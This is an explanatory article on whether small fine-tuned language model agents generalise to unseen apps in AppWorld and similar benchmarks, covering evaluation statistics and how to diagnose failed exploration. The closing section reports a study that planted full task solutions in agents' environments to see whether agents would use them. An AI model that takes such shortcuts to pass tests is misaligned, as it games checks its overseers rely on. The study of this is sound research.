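# Small language model agents on applications they were not trained on: how well they generalise, and why they explore new APIs badly

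## What a small agent has to do when it meets an unseen application

A language model agent is a language model that operates other software. A person makes a request in ordinary language, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns a result, and the model reads the result before writing the next command. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Most agents follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes a few lines of reasoning before each command. A trajectory is the complete record of one attempt, including the reasoning, commands and results.

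The commands reach an application through its application programming interface (API). Strictly, the term covers everything an application offers to other programs, but researchers who work on agents use it for a single named operation, such as searching for songs or deleting an account. The application's documentation contains a specification for each API, listing its name, a one-line description, the type and default value of every argument, any limits on those values, and the fields returned on success or failure.

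An application is unseen if none of its APIs appeared in the agent's training tasks. The underlying model's pretraining data may still have included a lot about the real product, which can mislead the agent. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), for example, uses a simulated Spotify and instructs its agent not to call `spotipy`, a public Python package for the real one.

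"Small" has no agreed definition, but nearly all the models that researchers have trained for this work have at most about 40 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and most have between 1.7 and 32 billion. The more common way to build an agent is to surround a very large commercial model with purpose-built software. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that where the domain is well defined, developers can instead train the necessary skills into a small open model, which anyone can host, and deploy it without the surrounding software. The training need not cost much. In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters in about 6.6 hours on four data-centre GPUs. A commercial model costs money for every task, so the total grows with use. On Princeton's HAL leaderboard, *AppWorld Challenge*, one agent built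 on GPT-4o cost $451 for 417 tasks, a little more than a dollar each, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and that price is out of date.

But a small model needs the training. The 14-billion-parameter model that Pu and colleagues used solved about a third of one set of test tasks before training and more than four fifths afterwards. According to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), early agents relied on handcrafted prompts and strong proprietary models. Developers have since turned to two kinds of training.

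In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects trajectories that solve tasks, often from a stronger model, and trains the small model to reproduce them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 many times on training tasks that come in groups of three. They kept the groups in which at least the first two tasks succeeded, which left 1,129 examples. They trained their small model to reproduce only what the agent had written, and excluded the software's replies because an agent never has to produce them.

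In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts. Pu and colleagues had their model try each of 90 training tasks 32 times. An automatic test marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. Training then made the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts that scored above the average for the same task, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. The updated model made the next round of attempts, for 90 rounds in all. A single score for a whole attempt is called an outcome reward. With this kind of reward, the developer does not have to supply worked solutions, but the score does not show which steps in a trajectory led to the pass.

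With either method, the model trains only on the applications in its training tasks. To test it on others, researchers need a collection of applications so that they can keep some out of training, and most researchers use AppWorld.

### AppWorld

AppWorld, a benchmark that Harsh Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, simulates nine everyday apps: Amazon, Gmail, Spotify, Venmo (payments between friends), Splitwise (shared expenses), SimpleNote, Todoist (to-do lists), a file system and a phone. According to PyPI's *AppWorld* page, the apps have 457 APIs and hold the digital activity of about 100 fictitious people. Fang and colleagues later counted 473 APIs in the released version, ten of which belong to two helper apps. The `api_docs` app serves the documentation, and `supervisor` holds the personal details of the agent's user, including passwords, addresses and payment cards.

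The agent works by writing Python, so one step can contain a loop or several API calls. The environment runs each block of code, prints the output and keeps the variables for later blocks. Writing code seems to help. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a variant of the benchmark in which the agent must also consult its user. Agents that wrote code did better in most cases than agents that used a model's built-in function calling.

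AppWorld builds its tasks from templates called scenarios. A scenario might be an order for a shirt on Amazon, with blanks for the colour and size, which AppWorld fills in three ways to make three tasks. Each scenario has a program that prepares the databases, a solution that shows the task is possible, and a set of tests. The tests compare the databases before and after the attempt, and they require every expected change and no unexpected ones. An agent can therefore reach the goal by any route, but it fails if it buys the right shirt and also deletes an email.

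| Split | Tasks in the original design | Tasks in the released version | Amazon or Gmail needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 105 | 90 | No |
| Development | 60 | 60 | No |
| Test-Normal | 168 | 168 | No |
| Test-Challenge | 417 | 417 | In every task |

The original design has 750 tasks in 250 scenarios. Pu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both count only 90 training tasks in the data they used. Wang and colleagues report 105, although the 30 training scenarios from which they collected expert runs also contain 90 tasks. The training set is small by any count, and Wang and colleagues made it smaller for reinforcement learning by leaving out the hardest tasks, which left 24 scenarios.

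Amazon and Gmail are the unseen applications. They don't appear in the training tasks, the development tasks (which developers use to choose settings) or Test-Normal, but every Test-Challenge task needs at least one of them. Researchers therefore call Test-Normal in-distribution and Test-Challenge out-of-distribution.

Task goal completion (TGC), which some papers call task success rate, is the percentage of tasks for which the agent's solution passes all the tests. Scenario goal completion (SGC) is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent solves all three tasks. SGC is much stricter, because an agent that solved exactly two tasks in every scenario would have a TGC of 67 and an SGC of zero. The gap is smaller in practice but still wide. Pu and colleagues' agent, for example, reached a TGC of 67.6 and an SGC of 50.4 on Test-Challenge. An SGC well below the TGC means that the agent often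 solves one version of a request but fails on another that differs only in its details.

### Three calls to the documentation

AppWorld's standard prompt gives the agent three calls with which to find out everything else:

```python
apis.api_docs.show_app_descriptions()
apis.api_docs.show_api_descriptions(app_name='spotify')
apis.api_docs.show_api_doc(app_name='spotify', api_name='login')
```

The top line lists the available apps. The middle line lists one app's APIs by name, with a short description of each. The bottom line returns the full specification of one API. The agent has to run them in order, because it needs an app's name to list its APIs and an API's name to fetch its specification.

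The prompt also contains a demonstration, which *PEARL* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, reproduces in full. In it, an agent counts the playlists in a user's Spotify library in ten steps, six of which are documentation calls. The agent learns from the specification of `show_playlist_library` that the API returns five playlists at a time unless the caller asks for more, up to a maximum of 20. It therefore writes a loop that requests pages until one comes back empty, and counts 23 playlists instead of only the five on the first page.

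*PEARL* points out that the demonstration's line for looking up the Spotify password cannot run, because it builds a list of true-or-false values and then tries to read a password from one of them. Wang and colleagues print the same line in their example of how an ordinary agent logs in. An agent that copies it gets an error and must read the message and fix the code before it can log in to Spotify.

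During training, the agent can read documentation only for the training apps. At test time, as Fang and colleagues explain, it can fetch the specifications of Amazon and Gmail through the same three calls. Because the agent can reach anything in that documentation in one or two steps, Test-Challenge doesn't test whether a model has memorised Amazon's APIs. Much depends on whether the agent looks them up and then acts on what it has read.

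Training gives the agent some reason to call an API without reading its specification. *Skill-SD* (2026) includes a trajectory in which an agent logs in to Spotify, lists the app's 74 APIs, picks out `show_song_library` and calls it in the next step without opening the specification. The call works and returns five songs. Five is also the default page size for Spotify playlists, so the agent may have seen only the first page of a longer list. On an app the agent knows from training, skipping the specification often works, and it saves a step, which is useful because *PEARL*, Wang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues all stop an attempt after 40 turns. On an unseen app, an agent that skips the specification has to guess what it says.

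### An illustrative request: a desk lamp for the wish list

Suppose an agent has trained only on Spotify (music), Venmo (payments) and SimpleNote (notes), and its user asks it to add the cheapest desk lamp on Amazon to the wish list. The agent and the request are invented. The names of the shopping APIs are real and appear in Fang and colleagues' examples and logs, but the arguments and return fields of the wish-list call and the fields in the search results are made up.

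The agent begins by listing the apps, finds one called `amazon`, and lists its APIs. These include `search_products`, `show_product`, `add_product_to_cart`, `add_product_to_wish_list` and `show_wish_list`, among dozens of others. None of these names appeared in its training. If it had guessed `add_to_wishlist`, the environment would have returned an error, which would only waste a step. Guessing a plausible name that does exist is riskier, because a call to `add_product_to_cart` would succeed and put the lamp in the cart instead of the wish list.

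The agent logs in almost exactly as it did in training. It requests the user's passwords from the `supervisor` app, takes the Amazon entry instead of the Spotify one, and sends it to the login API with the user's email address. It gets back an access token, a string that proves it has logged in, and has to pass that token to every API that handles private data. *PEARL* describes an agent that requested the user's alarms from the phone app without a token and received an authorisation error.

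An agent can reuse part of what it knows about searching in other apps. Fang and colleagues sorted AppWorld's 463 ordinary APIs into 14 functions, such as creating an object, listing candidates or sending something, and they give `search_products` and `search_songs` as a pair with the same function in different apps. An agent that has searched for songs knows roughly what a search needs and returns, but not which options the product search has. Spotify sorts playlists by title or date of creation, whereas in the logs of Amazon searches, agents sort by price and set a maximum price. An agent that reads the specification can ask for the cheapest lamps first and look at the top result instead of collecting all the lamps and comparing them itself.

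In that case it will need the paging loop, another habit from training that works on any app with long lists. But it may also copy the loop's page limit, which can be too low for the new app. The loop in the Spotify demonstration stops after ten pages, or 50 items at five per page. That was enough for 23 playlists, but in a shop with 60 desk lamps and the same page size, it would miss the last ten, and the cheapest could be among them.

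Next the agent has to read the results. A Spotify playlist has a `playlist_id` and a `title`. Suppose an Amazon product has a `product_id` and a `name`. If the agent writes code that reads a product's `title`, as it would for a playlist, the code will crash. The agent can avoid this by first checking the field names, either in the specification or by printing a single result.

Then it opens the specification of `add_product_to_wish_list` and makes the call, with arguments that are again illustrative:

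```python
apis.amazon.add_product_to_wish_list(
    access_token=amazon_token,
    product_id=lamp["product_id"]
)
```

If the agent had instead skipped the specification and passed the lamp's name, the error might have shown that `product_id` was missing, and the agent could have corrected itself. In a trial call like this, the agent doesn't know that the call is right, but it learns something from the result. Agents sometimes learn an app's rules this way. In a log that Fang and colleagues publish, an agent tries to add gift wrapping to a product on Amazon and learns from the error that the product has to be in the cart first.

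Trial calls are riskier than reading specifications, because a successful call may change the databases. If the agent puts the lamp in the cart to see what happens and then adds it to the wish list, it has met the request but will probably still fail the task, because the tests check for unexpected changes. To avoid this, it would have to notice that the lamp is still in the cart and remove it.

Finally, the agent calls `show_wish_list` to check its work and tells the `supervisor` app that the task is complete. It attaches no answer because the user asked for an action, not information. Habits like these are general enough for a developer to write down in advance. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) gives its AppWorld agent a starting list of seven habits that would work as well on Amazon as on Spotify. They include reading an API's specification before calling it, fetching passwords from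 the `supervisor` app, looping over pages and marking the task complete.

If the agent sorts by price, the careful route takes about eleven steps, five of them documentation calls, so a limit of 40 turns leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Real Test-Challenge tasks can leave much less room. In the gift-wrapping log, the agent had to compare two ways of wrapping a pair of earphones and then place the order. It succeeded after 29 calls, not counting the login and documentation calls, which Fang and colleagues left out.

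## Testing whether an agent generalises to unseen applications

Developers who train an agent on AppWorld usually report separate scores for Test-Normal and Test-Challenge, and the Test-Challenge score is nearly always lower. Test-Challenge introduces Amazon and Gmail, which the agent did not see in training, but its tasks are also harder for other reasons, and the score drops even for models that were not fine-tuned on AppWorld. The drop alone therefore does not show that training failed to transfer.

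### Harder tasks as well as unseen apps

*TabAgent* (2026), a paper on replacing parts of an agent with cheap classifiers, gives figures for the difference in difficulty. An average Test-Normal task involves 1.5 apps, 8.2 different APIs and 42.5 API calls. An average Test-Challenge task involves 2.0 apps, 10.5 APIs and 46.8 calls. The extremes are much further apart, with a maximum of 244 calls on Test-Normal and 649 on Test-Challenge. (Because one turn can contain a loop, even such tasks can fit within 40 turns.)

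Researchers disagree about what the harder split measures. Wang and colleagues present it as a test of generalisation to unfamiliar APIs. *ExpHarness* (2026) calls it the "Compositional" split and describes it as a test of coordinating several apps, but its description omits the unseen apps. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) accurately describes the split as having both more complex sequences and new apps.

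The effect of difficulty shows up in models that were not fine-tuned on AppWorld. The table combines the original GPT-4o scores from Trivedi and colleagues with later results, including those in *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The drops are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Model | Tested by | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
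| GPT-4o | Trivedi and colleagues | 48.8 | 30.2 | 18.6 |
| OpenAI o1 | Chen and colleagues | 61.9 | 36.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chen and colleagues | 39.2 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Fang and colleagues | 70.2 | 63.1 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fang and colleagues | 70.8 | 58.5 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Fang and colleagues | 70.2 | 55.6 | 14.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Fang and colleagues | 58.3 | 54.9 | 3.4 |
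| GLM-5.1 | Lee and colleagues | 86.5 | 81.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lee and colleagues | 95.3 | 86.8 | 8.5 |

The 2026 models score lower on Test-Challenge than on Test-Normal, as the older GPT-4o and o1 do. None of these models was fine-tuned on Spotify or Venmo, so the drop can't come from losing that advantage on Amazon. Lee and colleagues provide a control, because they trained small models only on invented applications, which made every AppWorld app unseen. Their best model still dropped from 74.5 on Test-Normal to 65.4 on Test-Challenge.

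### Comparing the gain from training on each split

Testing the model both before and after training, under the same conditions, shows how much it gains on each split. Chen and colleagues report both sets of scores for Qwen2.5-32B, which they trained with reinforcement learning on 24 scenarios. After training, the model scored 25.6 points lower on Test-Challenge than on Test-Normal, but the gap was already 18.2 points before training.

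| | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Score before training | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Score after training | 71.3 | 45.7 |
| Gain in points | 32.1 | 24.7 |
| Share of failures removed | 53% | 31% |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.35 | 1.15 |

How well the training transferred depends partly on how the gains are measured. In points, the gain on Test-Challenge was 77% of the gain on Test-Normal. Chen and colleagues report the gains as percentages of the starting scores, 81% on Test-Normal and 117% on Test-Challenge. This makes training look more helpful on unseen apps, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. Measuring the share of failures removed makes training look more helpful on Test-Normal, where the higher starting score left fewer failures to remove.

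Log-odds avoid this particular problem, because the gain has the same size whether one counts passes or failures. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. On Test-Normal, the trained model's odds rose from 0.64 to 2.48, a factor of about 3.9, or about 1.35 in log-odds. On Test-Challenge, they rose from 0.27 to 0.84, a factor of about 3.2, or 1.15 in log-odds.

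The log-odds scale gives more weight to a percentage point near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, whereas going from 85% to 95% adds 1.21. This matters when models are already good. Gemini 3.1 Pro drops by 8.5 points and GPT-4o by 18.6, but Gemini's failure rate nearly triples, from 4.7% to 13.2%, and its drop is larger in log-odds.

Qwen2.5-32B reached 45.7% on Test-Challenge. It would have reached about 51% if its log-odds had risen as much as they did on Test-Normal, or about 53% if its score had risen by as many percentage points, so it fell short by five to seven points. Its log-odds gain on Test-Challenge was still about 85% of its gain on Test-Normal, so most of what it learned was apparently useful on tasks with unseen apps.

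The comparison still can't show what causes the shortfall. The unfamiliar apps may be responsible, or training may help less on long tasks with several apps, even when the apps are familiar. Using log-odds doesn't settle this, because it only corrects for the starting score and relies on the assumption that an equal change in odds means an equal improvement.

A stricter experiment would keep the test tasks the same and change the training. A developer could train one copy of a model on tasks that use Venmo, train another on the same number of tasks without Venmo, and test both on new tasks that need Venmo. Any difference in their scores beyond chance would come from the training rather than from the difficulty of the test. AppWorld's 30 training scenarios are probably too few for this, but a developer with more tasks could repeat the experiment for several apps.

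In either design, the developer has to keep the unseen app out of every decision made before the final test, including which saved version of the model to use. Chen and colleagues chose the version that scored best on AppWorld's development tasks. This protects the test, but the development tasks contain only familiar apps, so the chosen version may not handle new apps best. A development app absent from both training and the final test would help with that choice.

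### How much of a difference could be chance

Test-Challenge has 417 tasks, which sounds like a lot, but scores on it still vary by a few points through the luck of which tasks are in it. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent that solves 15% of Test-Challenge, the standard error is about 1.7 points. On different samples of equally hard tasks, the agent's score would fall within 1.7 points of its true rate about two times in three. If two agents were tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, so a score of 18% against 15% would be weak evidence that the higher-scoring agent is better. Test-Normal is smaller, and a score of 50% on it has a standard error of nearly four points.

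The three tasks in a scenario are not independent, however, because an agent that can solve one is likely to solve the other two. The trained Qwen2.5-32B passed 45.7% of tasks. If its results on the three tasks had been independent, it would have solved all three in about 10% of scenarios, but it did so in 26.6%.

In the extreme case where all three tasks in a scenario always pass or fail together, Test-Challenge has only 139 independent items, and the standard error at a score of 15% rises to three points. If the correlation between tasks from the same scenario is 0.5, the standard error is about 2.5 points. A developer can estimate the standard error by drawing 139 scenarios at random with replacement, keeping each scenario's three tasks together, recalculating the score, and repeating this a few thousand times. To compare two agents on the same tasks, the developer should recalculate the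 difference between their scores in each draw, because many of the same tasks are hard for both agents.

Scores also vary between test runs and between training runs. Chen and colleagues ran one trained model five times and found a standard deviation of 1.3 points on each split. They then repeated the whole training process three times, and the standard deviation rose to 4.8 points on Test-Normal and 3.4 on Test-Challenge. The average scores were 66.4 and 41.7, compared with 71.3 and 45.7 for the model they selected. Someone who trains a model once with the same recipe should expect a result closer to the averages. The comparison of gains still holds when the averages are used, since they imply gains of 27.2 points on Test-Normal and 20.7 on Test-Challenge, or 1.12 and 0.99 in log-odds.

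These errors matter even more for a difference between two gains, because it depends on four scores. For the selected model, the gains differ by 7.4 points, with a standard error of about six points if the four scores are treated as independent single runs. In log-odds, the difference is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.28. The true error should be smaller because the same tasks were tested before and after training and the scores were averaged over several runs, but the grouping of tasks makes it larger. This one model's scores are therefore not enough to show that the training transferred incompletely, though they are also compatible with a shortfall considerably larger than seven points.

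Running a model more times reduces only part of the error. Lee and colleagues ran each model eight times, and GLM-5.1's score on Test-Challenge had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. That figure measures how much the score varies between runs on the same 417 tasks. It doesn't measure how much the score might change with different tasks, or with unseen apps other than Amazon and Gmail, the only two in Test-Challenge.

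### Why scores from different papers don't line up

In the table of untrained models, GLM-5.1 scored 81.9 on Test-Challenge when Lee and colleagues tested it, but its successor, GLM-5.2, scored 54.9 when Fang and colleagues did. The 27-point difference is far too large to be sampling error, and it would be strange if the newer model were that much worse. The most plausible explanation is that the two groups ran the test differently.

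Both groups used a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is). Lee and colleagues allowed 50 steps, and Fang and colleagues 40. Ten extra steps would help on long tasks but probably don't account for the whole difference. Fang and colleagues prompted the model to write one small block of code at each step, which uses up turns, and their configuration caps each turn at 2,000 generated tokens (words or pieces of words). If that cap applied to GLM-5.2, it could have cut off long reasoning before the model reached the code. Finding the cause would require running both models under both setups.

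Setup can matter as much as the choice of model. On Princeton's leaderboard, *AppWorld Challenge*, the same version of GPT-4o scored 30.2%, 19.7%, 19.2% and 18.0% in four runs with different costs. The run that scored 19.7% cost more than the one that scored 30.2%.

Other papers differ in settings that results tables rarely show. Chen and colleagues limited each turn to 1,500 tokens and cut any API response longer than 3,000, so the agent might not see the end of a long list of products. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) allowed 8,192 tokens per turn, started with an evaluation temperature of 0.1 and ran each test task once.

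The training data differ as well. Chen and colleagues found only 57 of the 60 development tasks available. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* uses 55 of them, leaving out two with bugs in their definitions. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) adds all 57 to the training set, for 147 training tasks instead of the usual 90. Amazon and Gmail remain unseen, but having 63% more training tasks gives an agent an advantage unrelated to its training method.

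Taking a baseline from another paper is therefore risky, even when the model has the same name. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with a standard form of reinforcement learning and reached 70.8 on Test-Normal and 61.2 on Test-Challenge, but their main comparison doesn't include scores for the model before training. Lee and colleagues measured the untrained model at 25.2 and 15.4. Subtracting their scores from Fang's gives a gain of about 46 points on both splits, but given what happened with the two GLM models, this isn't safe evidence of complete transfer. The baseline has to be measured with the same prompt, turn limit, token limits and sampling settings as the trained model.

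Leaderboards don't solve the problem. StonyBrookNLP's *AppWorld Leaderboard* (2024), the repository behind the benchmark's official ranking, requires results on both test splits, so developers can't submit only the easier one. But its submission command has fields for the method and model names, brief notes and a link, with no separate fields for turn limits or training data.

Public copies and summaries of AppWorld results also disagree on who leads. Princeton's board lists only models from 2024 and earlier, with GPT-4o first at 30.2% on Test-Challenge. IBM Research's undated post *Introducing CUGA* ranks the company's own agent, CUGA, first. The *AppWorld* page from Stanford's AIMS Lab, which draws on submissions to the official leaderboard, ranks Qwen3-14B first of eight models, at 73% of the tasks in its data. That figure combines the two splits and is almost certainly for a fine-tuned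 version, since Lee and colleagues measured the untrained model at 33.2 on Test-Normal and 16.3 on Test-Challenge. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B both trail Gemini 3.1 Pro, for which Lee and colleagues report 95.3 and 86.8 on the same splits, so a high place on one of these lists is weak evidence of how an agent compares with current models.

### How new an unseen application really is

An unseen application can still have familiar functions, like the product search in the desk-lamp example, so Fang and colleagues distinguish new domains from new functions. A payment app would be new in both ways to a model that had never seen an API that moves money.

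AppWorld mostly tests agents on new apps with familiar functions. Sending an email resembles sending a text message, and putting a product on a wish list resembles adding a song to a playlist. A good score on Test-Challenge is evidence that an agent can handle new apps of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that the agent could use an application for, say, running laboratory equipment, where neither the objects nor the operations resemble anything in training.

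But the boundary depends on how finely one sorts the functions. Fang and colleagues put orders, returns, subscriptions and approvals into one class because they all commit the user to something. An agent that has learned to start a music subscription has seen this class, but it may not have learned the conditions for returning a parcel. Three people who checked the sorting of AppWorld's APIs agreed closely (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is complete agreement). This shows that people can apply the classes consistently, but not that skills transfer equally well within each class.

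The base model's prior knowledge also makes it harder to say which applications are unseen. Amazon and Gmail are widely discussed on the web, so a model that has never trained on AppWorld's versions has still learned what a shopping cart is and that an email can have several recipients. Fang and colleagues suggest that some proprietary models do well on Test-Normal because their training data may already cover related apps and examples of tool use. The same could be true of Test-Challenge. An agent that does well on Amazon may do worse on a company's internal stock system that was absent from its base model's training data.

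Comparing gains helps here, because the base model has the same knowledge before and after training. But it doesn't remove the problem, since training may teach the agent to make better use of what it already knew about Amazon, and the agent would have no such knowledge of the stock system. A developer could check by giving the app, its APIs and its return fields neutral invented names, updating the documentation to match, and rerunning the test. If the score fell sharply, the agent had probably relied on recognising the product. An invented application with its own rules would be an even harder test.

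The benchmark may also leak into training data. To reduce this risk, StonyBrookNLP stores submitted results in encrypted files and asks participants not to post them unencrypted. Stanford's AIMS Lab has since decrypted the submissions and published the task instructions and which tasks each model passed. The pass and fail results don't reveal the solutions, but the tasks are no longer unseen for a model trained on the instructions.

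### OfficeBench and FTRL as second tests

Test-Challenge has only two unseen apps, so a result on another benchmark is useful. OfficeBench, from Zilong Wang and colleagues (2024), covers office work such as extracting data from spreadsheets, scheduling meetings and sending emails. It has eight applications but only 20 APIs, so an agent has much less to search through than in AppWorld. The agent makes one structured call at a time and can't write Python, so the benchmark also tests whether its skills depend on the format it learned.

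Lee and colleagues excluded OfficeBench tasks that were unsolvable or required reading text from images, which left 26 tasks with two applications and 46 with three. They allowed 30 steps. GLM-5.1 passed 90.2% of the two-application tasks and 74.3% of the three-application tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.0% and 77.7%. GPT-4o passed 74.5% and 50.9%, far better than on AppWorld. Small models also start from a higher level than on AppWorld, and the untrained Qwen3.5-9B passed 68.6% and 46.4%. With 72 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of nearly six points, so OfficeBench can confirm only large gains.

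OfficeBench has no built-in division between familiar and unseen apps. All eight are unseen for an agent trained elsewhere, but only if its training data exclude them. Lee and colleagues point out that Simia, a published set of synthetic training data, uses OfficeBench's own APIs. OfficeBench therefore doesn't test how well a model trained on Simia generalises to unseen apps.

FTRL, from Junjie Ye and colleagues, is a set of questions that an agent answers by calling tools, sometimes in several steps. Each question comes with a fixed set of tool specifications, so the agent doesn't have to look up documentation. To create an unseen portion, Fang and colleagues held out the tools of five subject domains: health, music, politics, sports and zoology. Tools in other domains still had the same functions, so they tested new functions separately by holding out three whole function classes.

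The main score, Solve-F1, combines precision (the share of calls that led to a solved part of the question) with recall (the share of required parts the agent solved). If an agent solves three of four parts in six calls, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.75, and its Solve-F1 is 0.6. Every extra call lowers precision, so a trial call reduces the score even if the agent learns something useful from it. In AppWorld, a harmless trial call doesn't lower the score unless the agent runs out of turns.

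Held-out questions can also be easier than familiar ones. In FTRL, GPT-5.5 scored 33.1 on the questions from familiar domains and 54.3 on the held-out ones, and the three other untrained models that Fang and colleagues tested all did better on the held-out questions too. Unfamiliar tools can't explain the gap, because nobody had fine-tuned these models on either group. The held-out questions seem to be easier, so a trained agent that does well on them hasn't necessarily generalised.

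The test also has only 32 questions from unfamiliar domains, against 168 from familiar ones. Each of the 32 is worth about three points, and a simple pass rate of 50% would have a standard error of almost nine points. Fang and colleagues followed an earlier protocol and used the FTRL test questions to choose training settings for both their own method and its competitors. This keeps the comparison between methods reasonably even, but the scores are probably higher than the same agents would get on new questions.

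## Finding where exploration breaks down

A developer can't tell what to fix from a low score on unseen applications alone. The agent may never have opened Amazon's API list, or it may have read every specification and then looked at only the first page of results. The trajectory usually contains enough information to tell these failures apart.

### Reading a failed trajectory

It helps to begin with what the task needed and leave the error messages for later. A developer can list the required APIs from the task's worked solution. For each API, the developer then notes when its name first appeared in front of the agent, when the agent opened its specification, when it first made the call, and what it did with the reply. Here is an invented record for the desk-lamp request:

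| Required API | Name listed | Specification read | First call | What the agent did with the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `login` | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Saved the access token |
| `search_products` | Turn 3 | Never | Turn 6 | Took the cheapest of the first five lamps |
| `add_product_to_wish_list` | Turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 8 | Got an error, corrected an argument and succeeded |

The attempt failed at turn 6, when the agent searched without reading the specification and never saw the other pages. The only error message comes at turn 8, and the agent recovered from it, so someone who looked only for error messages would blame the wrong step. The cause to record is the earliest mistake the agent never corrected. A blank cell isn't always a mistake, since the agent may have found another route or guessed correctly.

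Most failures of exploration fit one of six stages:

| Stage | Sign in the trajectory | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never lists the app | No call for the app's API list | Name the app in the request and rerun |
| It reads the API list only in part | The required name was printed, but the agent never mentions or calls it | Rerun with a short list that includes the name |
| It invents a call, or calls before reading the specification | A name absent from the list, or a wrong argument that the specification would have corrected | Supply the specification just before the call |
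| It misreads a result or fetches one page | The number of items equals the page size, or the agent treats an empty result as proof that nothing exists | Fetch the next page, or repeat the call without its filter |
| An error ends the search | The agent repeats the same call, changes its goal or gives up | See whether the error or the specification held the missing value |
| It stops with a wrong idea | Its conclusion conflicts with earlier output, or it never tested the conclusion | Compare the conclusion with every earlier reply |

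A trajectory shows the order of events but not what caused the failure, so reruns are needed to test the cause. If the agent succeeds much more often when given what it was missing, the suspected stage is probably where exploration broke down. One rerun isn't enough, because the same agent can pass or fail the same task by chance.

Developers also need to compare failed attempts with successful ones. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) examined an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that ran office tasks on ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT services. API errors were about as common in its successful attempts as in its failed ones. A developer who read only the failures would have seen many API errors and might have spent weeks reducing them for little gain.

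All this reading should use a separate development app, since studying failures on Test-Challenge would spoil it as a test.

The published evidence on these stages comes mostly from large models and from smaller ones without fine-tuning. The one study here that fine-tuned small models tested them on hidden Python functions, not apps. The percentages from all these studies are useful for knowing which failures to look for, but not for predicting how often a small agent trained on Spotify and Venmo will fail in each way on Amazon.

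### Names that the agent sees but doesn't use

An agent that never lists the right app is easy to spot, and probably uncommon in AppWorld, where one call prints every app. A partly read list is harder to diagnose because it has two possible causes. The name the agent needed may never have reached the model, for instance because the developer's software shortens long replies, as Chen and colleagues' software did. Or the name may have reached the model but had no effect on what it did next.

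Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of the second case in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. They put a complete solution in each task's environment and recorded whether the agent saw the solution and whether the agent then opened or ran it. In AppWorld, the solution was an extra command in the top-level help text, with a note that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They also tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In both, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. Each agent tried each task ten times.

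| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |

The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the team had fine-tuned on command-line tasks. All three have more than 100 billion parameters. The AppWorld tasks came from the development set, so they needed only familiar apps. The prompt told agents to run the help command, which is why nearly all of them saw the offer.

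Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", a tendency to notice and investigate useful information that they weren't looking for. Another possible explanation is that a cautious agent might deliberately ignore a command that reveals the answer, because it looks like cheating or a trap.

The team tested this by having GLM-4.7 read the attempts in which an agent saw the solution and didn't use it. GLM-4.7 found no attempt on any benchmark in which an agent called the offer suspicious. On AppWorld, it judged that gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the offer in 78% of these attempts and mentioned it without following it up in another 21%. In one example, the agent copied out the list of apps, including `solution`, and went straight on to the phone app. The researchers checked 50 judgements by hand and found the quoted evidence correct.

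This makes deliberate suspicion unlikely, but GLM-4.7 judged only what the agents wrote in the three turns after each sighting. A model that learned in training to avoid such shortcuts may do so without stating a reason.

A result from Terminal-Bench is better evidence against caution. When the researchers put the solution in a file called `README.md`, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of attempts, compared with 37.1% for `solution.sh`. Agents have every reason to open a readme, so caution can't easily explain why this one so often didn't. But the researchers didn't try an innocent name on AppWorld, where agents used the solution least. More reasoning didn't help on AppWorld either, although it tripled the rate on Terminal-Bench. Caution may therefore still explain the AppWorld result. A cleaner test would add something useful that no agent has reason to refuse, such as an Amazon API that returns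 every search result at once.

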